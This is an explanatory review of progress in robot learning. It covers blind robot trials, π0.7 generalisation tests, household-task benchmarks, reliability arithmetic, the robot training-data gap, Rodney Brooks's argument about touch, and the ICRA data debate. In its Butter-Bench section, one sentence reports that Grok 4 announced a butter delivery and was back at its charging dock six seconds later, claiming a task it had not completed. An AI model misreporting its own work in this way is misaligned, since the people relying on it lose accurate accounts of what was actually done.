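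Someone who sets up a robot trial can influence the result without meaning to, for example by putting the apple where a favoured model tends to succeed. The Toyota team therefore did not tell its evaluators which model was running. Every model had one turn at each starting arrangement, in random order, and the evaluator put everything back in the same place by laying an image of the intended scene over the live camera picture. Each model had 50 trials on real robots per task and condition, and the team ran 1,800 of these trials in all. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports another 47,000 trials in simulation. Even with 50 trials, a robot whose true success rate is 50% will usually have a measured rate between 36% and 64%.

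Broad training helped, provided the model also received extra training on the task at hand, called fine-tuning. The hardest real-world tests were five long tasks absent from the original training, such as slicing an apple and fitting a rotor to a bicycle. The fine-tuned model succeeded significantly more often than the baseline on two of the five, and got significantly further through the task on four. The baseline never finished setting a breakfast table, and a broadly trained model did better on that task with only 15% of the demonstrations. The advantage also tended to grow when the team changed the conditions. In simulation, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 after the changes.

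This supports part of the founders' claim. Experience with other tasks makes a new one easier to learn, and in simulation the benefit increased steadily as the team added more varied training data. But the broadly trained model did not become a capable generalist. Without fine-tuning, it was never significantly better than the baseline in eight real-world comparisons on tasks from its training set, and was significantly worse in three. An error in data preparation, which the team found only after the tests, may have lowered its performance.

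The success rates are a poor measure of how useful such robots are, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for about half the attempts to fail. The statistics cover variation between trials, but not the variation that would appear if the team trained the same network again from the beginning. A trained network can also fail in odd ways. In a simulated task that required turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of trials, much less often than the baseline, and in 89 of the 200 trials the robot never left its starting position. This failure disappeared when the team changed the conditions, which normally makes a task harder.

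### π0.7 and unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence makes a bolder claim for π0.7, which Ai and colleagues say can combine skills from its training to perform new tasks, much as a language model can answer a question nobody has asked before. This would be a step towards general intelligence, but only for tasks a robot can do with a pair of grippers.

One test checked whether π0.7 follows instructions or merely repeats what its training recordings showed. In those recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The testers told π0.7 to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. It did much better than Physical Intelligence's earlier models, which struggled with this. Another task was to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when all the recordings showed food going from fridge to microwave. For this, π0.7 needed a separate image generator,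 which draws what the cameras should show after the next step. π0.7 receives this picture along with the instruction.

The shirt-folding test has the clearest human baseline. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding demonstrations on small, light arms and none on the UR5e, a heavier industrial arm. It used π0.7 to control two UR5e arms, with a shirt already laid flat on the table. For comparison, ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, each made three attempts with the same arms and no practice.

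| | Average progress through the task | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

With so few human attempts, the true success rates could easily differ by ten points or more. (One of the published numbers must be slightly off, because 24 successes in thirty attempts make 80% and 25 make 83.3%, so 80.6% is impossible.) The human baseline also comes from people folding a shirt through an unfamiliar and awkward machine, and they would surely have done better with their own hands. The test does show that a skill can carry over from one robot body to another. On the UR5e, π0.7 even gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits that robot's longer arms, whereas the operators of the small robot had tilted the gripper.

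The air-fryer test comes closest to a new task. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of its robots loading an air fryer. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato would not have worked, because the job has too many stages. A person therefore talked the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". With this coaching, π0.7 did far better than earlier models. The company then used the coaching sessions to train a second network to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Teaching a robot this way takes little effort, since nobody has to operate the arms. But a person had already worked out the plan, and the robot carried out steps such as opening an unfamiliar appliance.

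Appliances similar to the air fryer appeared in the training data, both in videos of people and in data from other laboratories. Ai and colleagues say the collection is so large that they cannot be certain which tasks are new. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old parts, and that a customer benefits equally whether a task is entirely new or a recombination. That is mostly true for a customer, but the difference matters more for predicting where the robot will fail. A robot that recombines familiar parts should cope much better with a new air fryer than with a situation in which no part is familiar.

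Another experiment suggests that the gains come from the variety of the data, not just its quantity. When the company removed the most varied fifth of its robot data, π0.7 became much worse at short new tasks. Removing a random fifth reduced performance much less.

Physical Intelligence reports that in its own tests, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Rivière and Denain, who surveyed the field two months before π0.7 appeared, found that companies rarely demonstrated transfer to new objects and places. They advised readers not to assume it, except for laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's earlier models had done in unfamiliar homes. On a set of difficult "Olympic" tasks, which included opening a lock with a key, the company's robots had averaged about 52%. Rivière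 and Denain also noted that Gemini Robotics 1.5, a later version of Google DeepMind's model, had plugged cables into the front panel of a computer. They knew of no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and visibility is poor.

### Two simulated benchmarks

Laboratories choose their own tasks, which makes their success rates hard to compare, whereas a benchmark gives everyone the same tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports widely different best results on two benchmarks for robots. The best method on RLBench succeeded in 89.4% of attempts, while the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K completed 12.4%.

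RLBench consists of short tasks in a simulator, such as picking up an object, stacking blocks or working a simple mechanism. The usual version has 18 tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. The best score rose from about 48% in 2022 to nearly 90% in 2025. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 household activities, which its designers took from surveys of what people want robots to do. The robot has to move around a house as well as handle things, and a single activity can involve many objects in several places.

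BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation. Stanford HAI describes it correctly in the main text but states in the chapter's opening highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", which makes the two numbers look like a comparison between the laboratory and the home. The difference between them has more to do with the length and complexity of the tasks than with the setting. A real home would add difficulties that neither benchmark measures.

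The 12.4% counts only activities that the robot finished completely. BEHAVIOR-1K also has a Q-score, which gives partial credit for each condition that the robot meets. A robot that puts three of four plates in the cupboard would get a Q-score of 0.75, but the activity would not count as complete. The winning team of the 2025 contest had a Q-score of 0.26 on test cases it had not seen.

By the 2026 contest, which had 100 activities, that result had already been surpassed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry that raised the Q-score on the 2025 activities from 0.260, the winning score a year earlier, to 0.371, although the organisers had cut the time limit by a quarter. Over all 100 activities, it scored 0.446, completed 27.3% and finished ninth.

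*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another system achieved a Q-score of 0.619 and fully succeeded in 41.4% of 500 attempts at the first 50 activities on the list. That success rate is more than three times the 2025 winner's, but the test conditions favoured the newer system. Its developers ran the tests themselves on public test cases, which a team can study and adjust its system to, whereas the 2025 winner was tested on cases that the organisers had held back.

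Performance is still uneven across tasks. The entry in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which came second in the contest, made microwave popcorn in at least 90% of attempts in each of three rounds of testing but never completed a pizza. Its success rates on the cabbage task were 40%, 10% and 40% in the three rounds. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* met about 65% of the conditions for making a pizza on average, but also never completed one in ten attempts.

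### Reliability over many steps

A robot can be good at every part of a job and still usually fail at the whole of it. Suppose that making a pizza takes n steps, that the robot succeeds at each with probability p, that the outcomes are independent, and that a single failure ruins the pizza. The chance of finishing is then p^n. With p = 0.95, this gives

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 for ten steps and 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36 for twenty.

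To finish a twenty-step job nine times out of ten, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the length of the jobs in BEHAVIOR-1K could alone account for the gap between the two benchmarks, even if no single step were harder than an RLBench task. A robot that had to do nineteen RLBench tasks in a row, with an 89.4% chance of success at each, would complete the series about 12% of the time. The close match with 12.4% is a coincidence, since the robots, tasks and methods differ. A modest improvement in each step can also look like a breakthrough. On a ten-step job, raising the success rate per step from 81% to 92% would raise complete success from about 12% to 43%.

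These calculations assume that the robot cannot recover. Now suppose it can try a failed step once more, with the same 95% chance of success, provided that it detects the failure. If it detects a fraction d of its failures, its success rate per step becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × d × 0.95

If it detects every failure, this is 0.9975.

| | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 60% | 36% |
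| Robot detects half its failures and retries once | 77% | 59% |
| Robot detects every failure and retries once | 98% | 95% |

A robot that can always detect a failure and try again does not need to be especially skilful. For long jobs, improving how well a robot recovers from failures can help more than an equally difficult improvement in the original movement.

Real failures can be harder to recover from than the ones in the table. A robot can try again after dropping a spoon, but not after breaking an egg. Retries also take time, and in the 2026 BEHAVIOR contest a robot had to finish within one and a half times the length of the human demonstration. Outside the contest, Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people even when things went well.

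Failures are also not independent. Imagine a robot that performs every step perfectly in 95% of kitchens and fails at everything in the remaining 5%, perhaps because its cameras cannot cope with shiny worktops. Its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it finishes a twenty-step job 95% of the time, not the 36% expected if failures were independent. In the bad kitchens, trying again is useless because the same problem will recur, so the robot needs a different approach or a person's help. A driverless taxi may be able to call a person for help, although the power cut in San Francisco showed the problems that arise when too many taxis call at once.

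### Language models in charge of robots

Detecting that a step has failed and choosing another approach depend partly on reasoning, so several companies divide the job. A language model decides what the robot should do next, and a VLA moves the arms. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI testing company Andon Labs, tested only the language model's part. It used a small wheeled robot with no arms, built on an iRobot base. The language model received camera images and a map, and chose from simple commands such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map, taking a photograph or sending a message. The robot's own software steered around obstacles.

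The robot had to deliver butter to someone in an office. Five tests each covered part of the job: finding the delivered packages, working out which bag held the butter, noticing that the recipient had left his usual place and asking where he was, waiting until he confirmed that he had taken the butter, and planning a route in stages of at most four metres. The sixth test combined the others into one delivery with a fifteen-minute limit. Six language models attempted each test five times. Three people did the same tests through a web page, using the same commands, without having seen the office or the tasks beforehand.

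The people averaged 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the language models, scored 40%, or 12 of 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, GPT-5 scored 30%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last at 7%.

Five attempts are too few to rank the models on any one test, because two successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The results that all the models share are more convincing. In 30 attempts, no model both noticed that the recipient had left and asked where he was. The models waited in only 3 of 30 attempts for him to confirm that he had the butter, whereas two of the three people did so. Grok 4 announced a delivery and was back at its charging dock six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it turned too far while trying to get a better view, reported that it was lost, and gave up.

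Some mistakes could have been dangerous with a larger machine. Once, a model recognised stairs as a hazard, drove closer to photograph them as a warning to staff, and went over the edge.

Sharrock and colleagues also conclude that special training for robots did not help. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained to reason about physical surroundings, scored 27%, against 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This evidence is weak, because the difference is 8 successes against 12, which could be chance, and Google has not said which Gemini model the robotics version came from. Its speed resembles that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Flash, which nobody tested, may have been the fairer comparison.

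All six models date from 2025, and there appears to be no public rerun of Butter-Bench with the stronger models of 2026. The nearest thing to an update comes from the household simulations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* mostly used π0.5, an older VLA from Physical Intelligence, but for some activities gave control to an agent based on Astra, apparently OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools for looking around and moving. On 14 activities that were hard for π0.5, the agent had a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for π0.5.

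The team chose those activities because π0.5 did badly at them, which partly explains the size of the gap. But selection does not explain Astra's high score on them, which was far above the 0.392 that π0.5 averaged over all 100 activities. At least in simulation, much of what π0.5 lacked on the hard activities may have been the ability to plan and change course, which more recordings of hand movements might not have supplied. If so, the result counts against the view that such recordings are the main thing robots need, and supports the expectation that progress in language models will carry over to robots. It does not answer Brooks's objection about touch, because an agent can move simulated objects without having to feel them slip.

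Agents may also be able to do without recorded movements. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), several agents work together on six of the BEHAVIOR activities that earlier entrants had failed. They receive a description of the activity and still pictures from one successful demonstration, but not the movements that produced it. They make 128 practice attempts in parallel copies of the simulated house. After each attempt, a report lists the goals they missed, the likely causes and the most helpful changes to their program. A fresh copy of the agent takes over the finished program for the test. A household robot could practise this way only if somebody first built an accurate enough simulation of the home.

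## Whether the methods behind language models will work for robots

Companies that train robots on recordings of movement expect the methods behind language models to work for robots too. But it may matter that there is far less recorded movement than text, and that the recordings may leave out something hands depend on, such as touch.

### What software has achieved

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI programs can cope with situations nobody has prepared them for. Critics of AI have often said that they can't. The test consists of small games on a grid, and the player has to discover the rules and the aim by making moves. People can solve all of the games. At the release, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

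A rise that steep in six months weakens the older doubts about machine reasoning. It counts especially against the view of Landgrebe and Smith, who expect trained systems to fail on cases unlike those in their training. They could reply, correctly, that a grid game is a far simpler system than a kitchen. The game doesn't change while the model computes its next move, every move has a definite result, and a wrong move breaks nothing. A robot has to act on imperfect camera images while objects roll, bend and slip.

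Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) contrasts AI that can read a scientific literature in an afternoon with robots that struggle to hold a pipette. It describes Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of mice hundreds of times. When asked what makes a good operation, she said that it was more of an art than a science. Her answer fits Dreyfus's argument that skill cannot be reduced to rules. It suggests that written instructions would not be enough to teach a robot the operation, and that engineers would need recordings of her hands at work.

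### The 100,000-year data gap

The text that language models train on existed before anyone thought of using it for training. Brooks pointed out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025) that companies building humanoids have to pay people to produce their data. The robot companies do not really dispute this. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Springenberg of Physical Intelligence treated finding a source of robot dexterity data equivalent to the web as a major open question.

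Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, 2025). The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data.

He explained the conversion in an interview for a podcast, Automated's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025). The idea, which he credits to a researcher at Physical Intelligence, is to measure all data in hours. For text, this means the time a person would take to read it. For robots, it means the time people spent operating them. A large vision-language model comes to about 1.2 billion hours. Goldberg counts 10,000 hours as a year, which makes 120,000 years. (A calendar year has 8,766 hours, so the strict figure is about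 137,000.)

Goldberg does not give his reading speed, but Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, a token being a word or part of one. With those rates,

300 words × 60 minutes × 1.3 tokens = 23,400 tokens an hour

and

1.2 billion hours × 23,400 tokens ≈ 28 trillion tokens

Large models train on many trillions of tokens, so the estimate is about the right size, although images would need a separate conversion rate. Sawtell-Rickson's own estimate is only 100 million hours, or about 2.3 trillion tokens at these rates. The answer therefore changes tenfold with the choice of model.

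Google and a group of universities had collected about 3,000 hours of robot data, and Physical Intelligence about 10,000. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives the gap of 120,000 to one. Goldberg wrote in his editorial that at current rates a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. He does not believe this, and on the podcast he called the calculation somewhat naive and said there were ways to shrink the number.

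The most obvious way to collect more training data is to use more robots. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data (the interview also appeared in The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). The time needed to collect as much data as a vision-language model is trained on therefore depends on how many robots are used.

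| Fleet | Hours of data a year | Years to reach 1.2 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots, eight hours a day, 250 days a year | 2 million | 600 |
| 1,000 robots, day and night | 8.8 million | 137 |
| 100,000 robots, eight hours a day, 250 days a year | 200 million | 6 |

If operators cost $20 an hour, their wages would total $24 billion regardless of the fleet's size. That is a huge sum for a robotics company, but it suggests that money is a bigger obstacle to closing the gap than time.

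A newsletter post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, works through a cheaper plan. It aims at 2 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for its Llama 2 language model. Because successive camera frames are nearly identical, it counts only one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. A single robot that never stopped would need

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ (10 × 31,557,600 seconds a year) ≈ 6,300 years

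The post raises this to 70,000 years because no robot collects useful data all the time. A thousand robots would need 70 years. The plan adds ten years of simulated data and ten years of video of people for every year of robot data. The post divides the 70 years by ten twice and concludes that the fleet could finish in 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

Dividing twice makes sense only if simulation and video multiply each other's value. If their contributions only add, each year of robot data amounts to 21 years' worth of data in total, and the job takes 3.3 years, which is still quick. The post acknowledges a more serious uncertainty about whether simulation and video can replace robot data at all. They might not if the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, and the fleet would then need the full 70 years.

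The number of hours also doesn't measure how varied the data is. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data in four years. That is over twenty times as much data as the largest teleoperation set he cites. He says a model trained on just 1% of it picks up packages more accurately than its predecessor. But because the data all comes from sorting packages, it would not teach a robot to fold a shirt.

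Nobody knows how much data a robot needs, either. Engineers gave one kind of model the 1.2 billion hours, but nobody has shown that skill requires that many. A six-year-old can button a shirt after living for about 50,000 hours, many of them asleep, though evolution gave the child a head start. VLAs also have a head start, from pictures and text. Goldberg, however, expects robots to need more data than language models did. A language model only has to choose the next word, while a robot has to choose a position and an angle for each hand and a movement for every joint.

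Collections have grown quickly since Goldberg made his estimate. The robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, when its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared that data no longer limited robotics. By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours, fifty times the set that Goldberg used for comparison. That cuts the gap from a factor of 120,000 to about 2,400. If the collection kept doubling every six months or so, it would reach 1.2 billion hours in five or six years. Two figures from one company are a poor basis for a forecast, but they show how much the 100,000-year estimate depends on a constant rate of collection. However, Generalist's recordings come from devices that people wear while they work, not from robots.

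### Where the data could come from

Goldberg discusses four sources of robot data, each with a serious weakness. Simulation is the cheapest. Robots have learned to fly, climb stairs and do backflips by practising in simulators. Handling objects is much harder to simulate, because the result depends on friction, slight deformations and exactly where a finger touches. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This is also a reason for caution about the BEHAVIOR-1K results, since a robot that can clear a simulated table has not had to deal with real friction.

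Simulation can still help with handling when the hard part is geometry rather than the handling itself. In stacking boxes on a pallet, the hard part is deciding where each box should go. Ambi's stacking machine learned to do this in a simulator, and Goldberg says it leaves 30% less empty space than a competing system.

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video of people, a third of the data gap he describes, though only some of it shows people using their hands. Video also does not record a finger's exact position in three dimensions, and computer vision can only approximate it. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models learn better from videos of people as the models grow. When a model had already trained on sufficiently varied robot data, adding recordings of people nearly doubled its performance in situations that only those recordings covered.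 Video may therefore supplement robot data rather than replace it.

Teleoperation records precisely what the robot did, but the operator's skill limits a robot that learns only by imitation. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust AI, notes that operators cannot feel the force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He guesses from videos that such systems are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels, which may be why robots are so often given that task.

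Cheaper equipment has made the recordings easier to collect. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, from the same newsletter as the fleet calculation, highlights two designs. ALOHA is a set of inexpensive arms that an operator controls by moving a matching pair, and a complete mobile kit costs little more than a single research arm used to. The Universal Manipulation Interface is a hand-held gripper that lets people record tasks anywhere without a robot. The post, written by someone who used to favour conventional planning methods, predicts that data will eventually solve robotics. It also predicts that the supply of human demonstrations will run out, after which robots will have to improve through their own practice.

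Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. General-purpose robots cannot supply the data needed to build them, because they do not exist. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements, so their recordings contain little variety. Goldberg therefore proposes starting with jobs such as sorting parcels, in which the objects vary but the task does not, and moving on to related jobs as the data accumulate. Waymo has done something similar with driving.

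Customers will not buy a robot that fails too often, so the first machines have to be reliable before they have much data. Goldberg would achieve this with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the job into parts, use geometry and physics to calculate values such as the joint angles that bring a gripper to a parcel, and test each part separately. They use learning where calculation does not work well. Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps.

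In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also predicts that working robots will generate the data that improves them. He thinks general-purpose robots are about to reach this stage, whereas Goldberg wants specialised machines to come first. Each man has co-founded a company that follows the route he recommends.

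### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks more data of the present kind will not be enough, because dexterity depends on touch, which the recordings mostly lack. His September 2025 essay starts with the successes of machine learning. Speech recognition systems usually learn from sound that engineers have already cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using techniques that go back to research on what people need to hear over the telephone. Networks that label photographs have a structure modelled on the visual system of cats and monkeys, which lets the networks recognise an object equally well anywhere in the picture. People had already invented text to record language so that others could read it at another time and place.

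Brooks argues that in all these cases, people knew how to capture the important part of the signal before they trained networks on it. Nobody knows how to do this for touch. There is no standard way to record what a hand feels, send it to somebody else and play it back.

To show how much hands rely on touch, he describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fails several times to pick up a match, drops one, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Robot hands have nothing comparable.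 Yet two of the best-known humanoid companies, Figure and Tesla, announced in 2025 that they would rely on video of people at work.

The films are weaker evidence than they seem. The woman had used her fingertips all her life and had no time to adapt to losing feeling in them. As one reader commented on the essay, a robot that never had touch might learn to rely on its cameras instead. The woman also completed the task, though slowly. Slowness matters to a factory owner, but Brooks told another reader that speed was not his point, and that robots would not learn these tasks at all with current methods. A film of someone completing a task without feeling in her fingertips does not support that claim.

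Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from that of factory workers and nurses, whom humanoids are supposed to replace. His example was reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several things by feel and pulling out the right one. A camera on the robot's head would not help with this, and although cameras in its fingers might, that is a different approach from learning from films of people.

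Robotic surgery is a stronger counterexample. The Investor's Podcast discusses the roles of touch and vision in it in *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*. For most of the technology's history, surgeons have felt little or nothing of the tissue through the controls, yet they learned to stitch it by watching a screen. So a skilled person can do very delicate work mainly by sight. But these surgeons already knew how thread and tissue behave when pulled, partly from having handled them, and a robot would need some way to learn this.

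A more general reply is that experts made the same kind of argument about language and were wrong. They expected that a machine would need some experience of heat to use the word "hot" properly. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him and most other researchers. The parallel is not exact, though, because a language model's training data are examples of what it has to produce, which is text. A robot has to produce forces, and a film of somebody opening a jar does not show how hard she gripped it.

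The best reply would be a robot that does dexterous work without a rich sense of touch, and there are now some candidates. Brooks's essay cites fifteen challenges from Holson that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off its own hand. Three months later Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved some very difficult manipulation tasks, apparently from this list, by fine-tuning its latest model. These seem to be the "Olympic" tasks on which Rivière and Denain reported an average success rate of about 52%. If the robots relied on cameras and joint positions, as π0.7 does, their successes count against the claim that such methods cannot learn these skills, though a robot that fails about half the time is not yet dexterous by human standards.

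Generalist claims much higher reliability. Its GEN-1 model folded boxes 200 times in a row without help, packed phones 100 times and packed blocks 1,800 times. The company reports a 99% success rate for several tasks, each after about an hour of practice data from the robot itself, but says that some other tasks it tried fell short of that. It also says that GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. As a rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n successes without a failure, which is 3% for the phones and 1.5% for the boxes, assuming the company did not pick its best run.

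The company reported these results itself and does not say what touch sensing the robots have, so the results may not test Brooks's claim at all. It collects data from people who wear its devices while handling objects directly, so they feel what they are doing. Even if the devices recorded only movement, touch would have shaped that movement, for instance when a worker pauses and tightens her grip. A network could therefore learn some of the effects of touch without measuring it. It would do less well when the right response depends on something that only the skin can detect, such as the first moment of a slip.

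Brooks's argument is strongest against companies that use only video, and he told a reader that he did not object to other kinds of sensor. In his essay, he praises an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements while its own touch sensors record each contact. He would like investors to put far more money into university work like this.

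Brooks also objects to how robots learn to move. They generally learn a rule that turns what they sense at each moment into the next movement, whereas he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Someone looking for keys in a bag, for example, feels for metal, ignores the phone and changes her grip when the keys catch on the lining. If Brooks is right, better sensors will not be enough, and engineers will also have to change what the network learns. VLAs that predict a second of movement at a time, and language models that give them instructions, already go some way towards this, though neither adjusts a plan by touch.

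### The debate in Atlanta

In May 2025, six roboticists debated the motion "Data will solve robotics and automation" at ICRA, one of the largest robotics conferences, with Goldberg as moderator. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published an account under the same title in *Science Robotics*. It describes the debate as being about the long-term influence of methods that train robots on large sets of demonstrations without a model of the physics.

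MIT CSAIL's article *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* lists Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT as the speakers for data. It lists Aude Billard of EPFL, Frank Park of Seoul National University and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT as the speakers for mathematical models, and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech as the advocate of a hybrid. A roboticist's blog post based on the video, *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), instead describes three speakers on each side, with Garg opening for data. The organisers had assigned the sides, and the speakers gradually moved to their own opinions in the discussion. All six favoured some mixture of data and models, so the opening speeches are better evidence of the arguments than of what the speakers believed.

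Rus, one of the main speakers for the data-driven approach, argued that physics provides clean models only for controlled surroundings. Nobody can write equations that cover folding laundry or working safely beside a person, so robots have to learn these things from experience. Her group already collects some of the data that Brooks says is missing. It records volunteers as they chop vegetables and pour liquids, using sensors that measure fingertip pressure and gaze as well as movement.

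Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. He said that as the team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Toyota's blind comparison, which also included apple slicing, found a more modest benefit from broad training.

Garg said that training on data gives roboticists, who have long been split into groups with incompatible methods, a common foundation. He argued that they may need a period of experiment before they can produce elegant theory. Rus and Tedrake made a similar point, noting that people built working ships and engines long before anyone fully understood why they worked.

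Billard compared a data set to a library of unopened books. She said that data are necessary, but that understanding comes from the model somebody extracts from them. She added that only new information helps, so a thousand more recordings of the same towel would add very little. This agrees with the π0.7 experiment, in which the variety of the data mattered more than the quantity.

Park complained about the cost of data and computing, and about rare failures. A robot that is right in more than 99% of cases may still cause a disaster in the rest, as self-driving cars have shown. Kaelbling likewise warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail. Goldberg mentioned a demonstration in which a robot shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a razor. Its controllers used no learning. With a learned controller, even a rare failure could injure the person being shaved.

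An engineer with a mathematical model of a robot arm can calculate in advance how hard it will press and set a limit. Such a guarantee is much harder to get from a network with billions of parameters. But engineers can add a conventional force limit to a learned controller, so this difficulty is a reason to combine the two methods rather than to avoid learning.

Two questions from the discussion suggest that the motion did not offer a real choice. Somebody asked how much fluid dynamics a bird knows, and Billard answered that the bird has a model in its brain, though not in the form of equations. If that counts as a model, then so does whatever a neural network learns from data, and her side could hardly lose. Another question concerned simulated data. Somebody has to write a physical model to produce such data, so a robot that learns backflips in a simulator is a success for both sides.

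Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, and asked how much of each is best. Her version of the question is more useful because engineers can investigate it one task at a time, by building in more or less knowledge and measuring how many demonstrations the robot then needs.

Most of the live audience seems to have leaned towards "false". That is unsurprising, since the motion claimed data would solve everything, and it is little evidence of how many would have rejected a mixture. Tedrake himself ended by saying that robotics would probably need both and might take decades.

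### Objections to language models themselves

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the more basic objection that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that a machine needs to predict how its actions will change the world, and that it does not gain this ability by learning to predict text. The ARC-AGI-3 results make his argument about text harder to defend for simple games, in which a model has to discover the effects of its moves, but they do not settle whether it holds for cloth and liquids. LeCun's alternative would also learn from large amounts of data, much of it video, so a company that accepted his criticism could still use most of its recordings.

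These claims are mostly about method. Goldberg accepts the argument in Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general learning methods eventually overtake hand-built ones, and he is certain that humanoid robots will come. Brooks and LeCun want machines to learn from different data or in a different way. If the critics are right, some companies will have to replace their sensors, recordings or networks, and the delay could be long. In the Robot Report interview, Goldberg said he did not expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within two, five or even ten years.

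## Competitions and robots at work

Much of what the public sees of robots comes from the companies that sell them, in short films of a machine tidying a room or jogging. A post on the blog Second Thoughts explains why such films are poor evidence of progress. The company may be showing the one success in a hundred attempts, may have arranged the room to suit the robot, or may have edited the film to hide pauses. If a robot succeeds one time in ten, a company that films twenty attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of recording at least one success.

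At a public contest, the organisers set the task and the date, every entrant faces the same course, and the audience sees the failures. But organisers tend to choose tasks that robots can nearly do. They also prepare the course and usually allow some human help, so a score means little unless you know what the robots did not have to do.

### The DARPA driving contests

In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, announced a race for driverless vehicles. Congress had set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but few research groups were working on the problem. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the prize was $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours.

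No vehicle came close to finishing the race on 13 March 2004. Fifteen qualified, but two teams withdrew and four vehicles failed in or just outside the start area. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, went furthest, travelling 7.4 miles before it left the road on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. Another vehicle flipped over at its first right-angled turn, one got tangled in wire, and one could not get past a rock the size of a football.

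Sandstorm also had the most help. Scientific American reported that before the start, fourteen people at workstations used satellite images and terrain models to go over every metre of the route and set the robot's speed and direction. Sandstorm still had to find the edge of the road with its own sensors.

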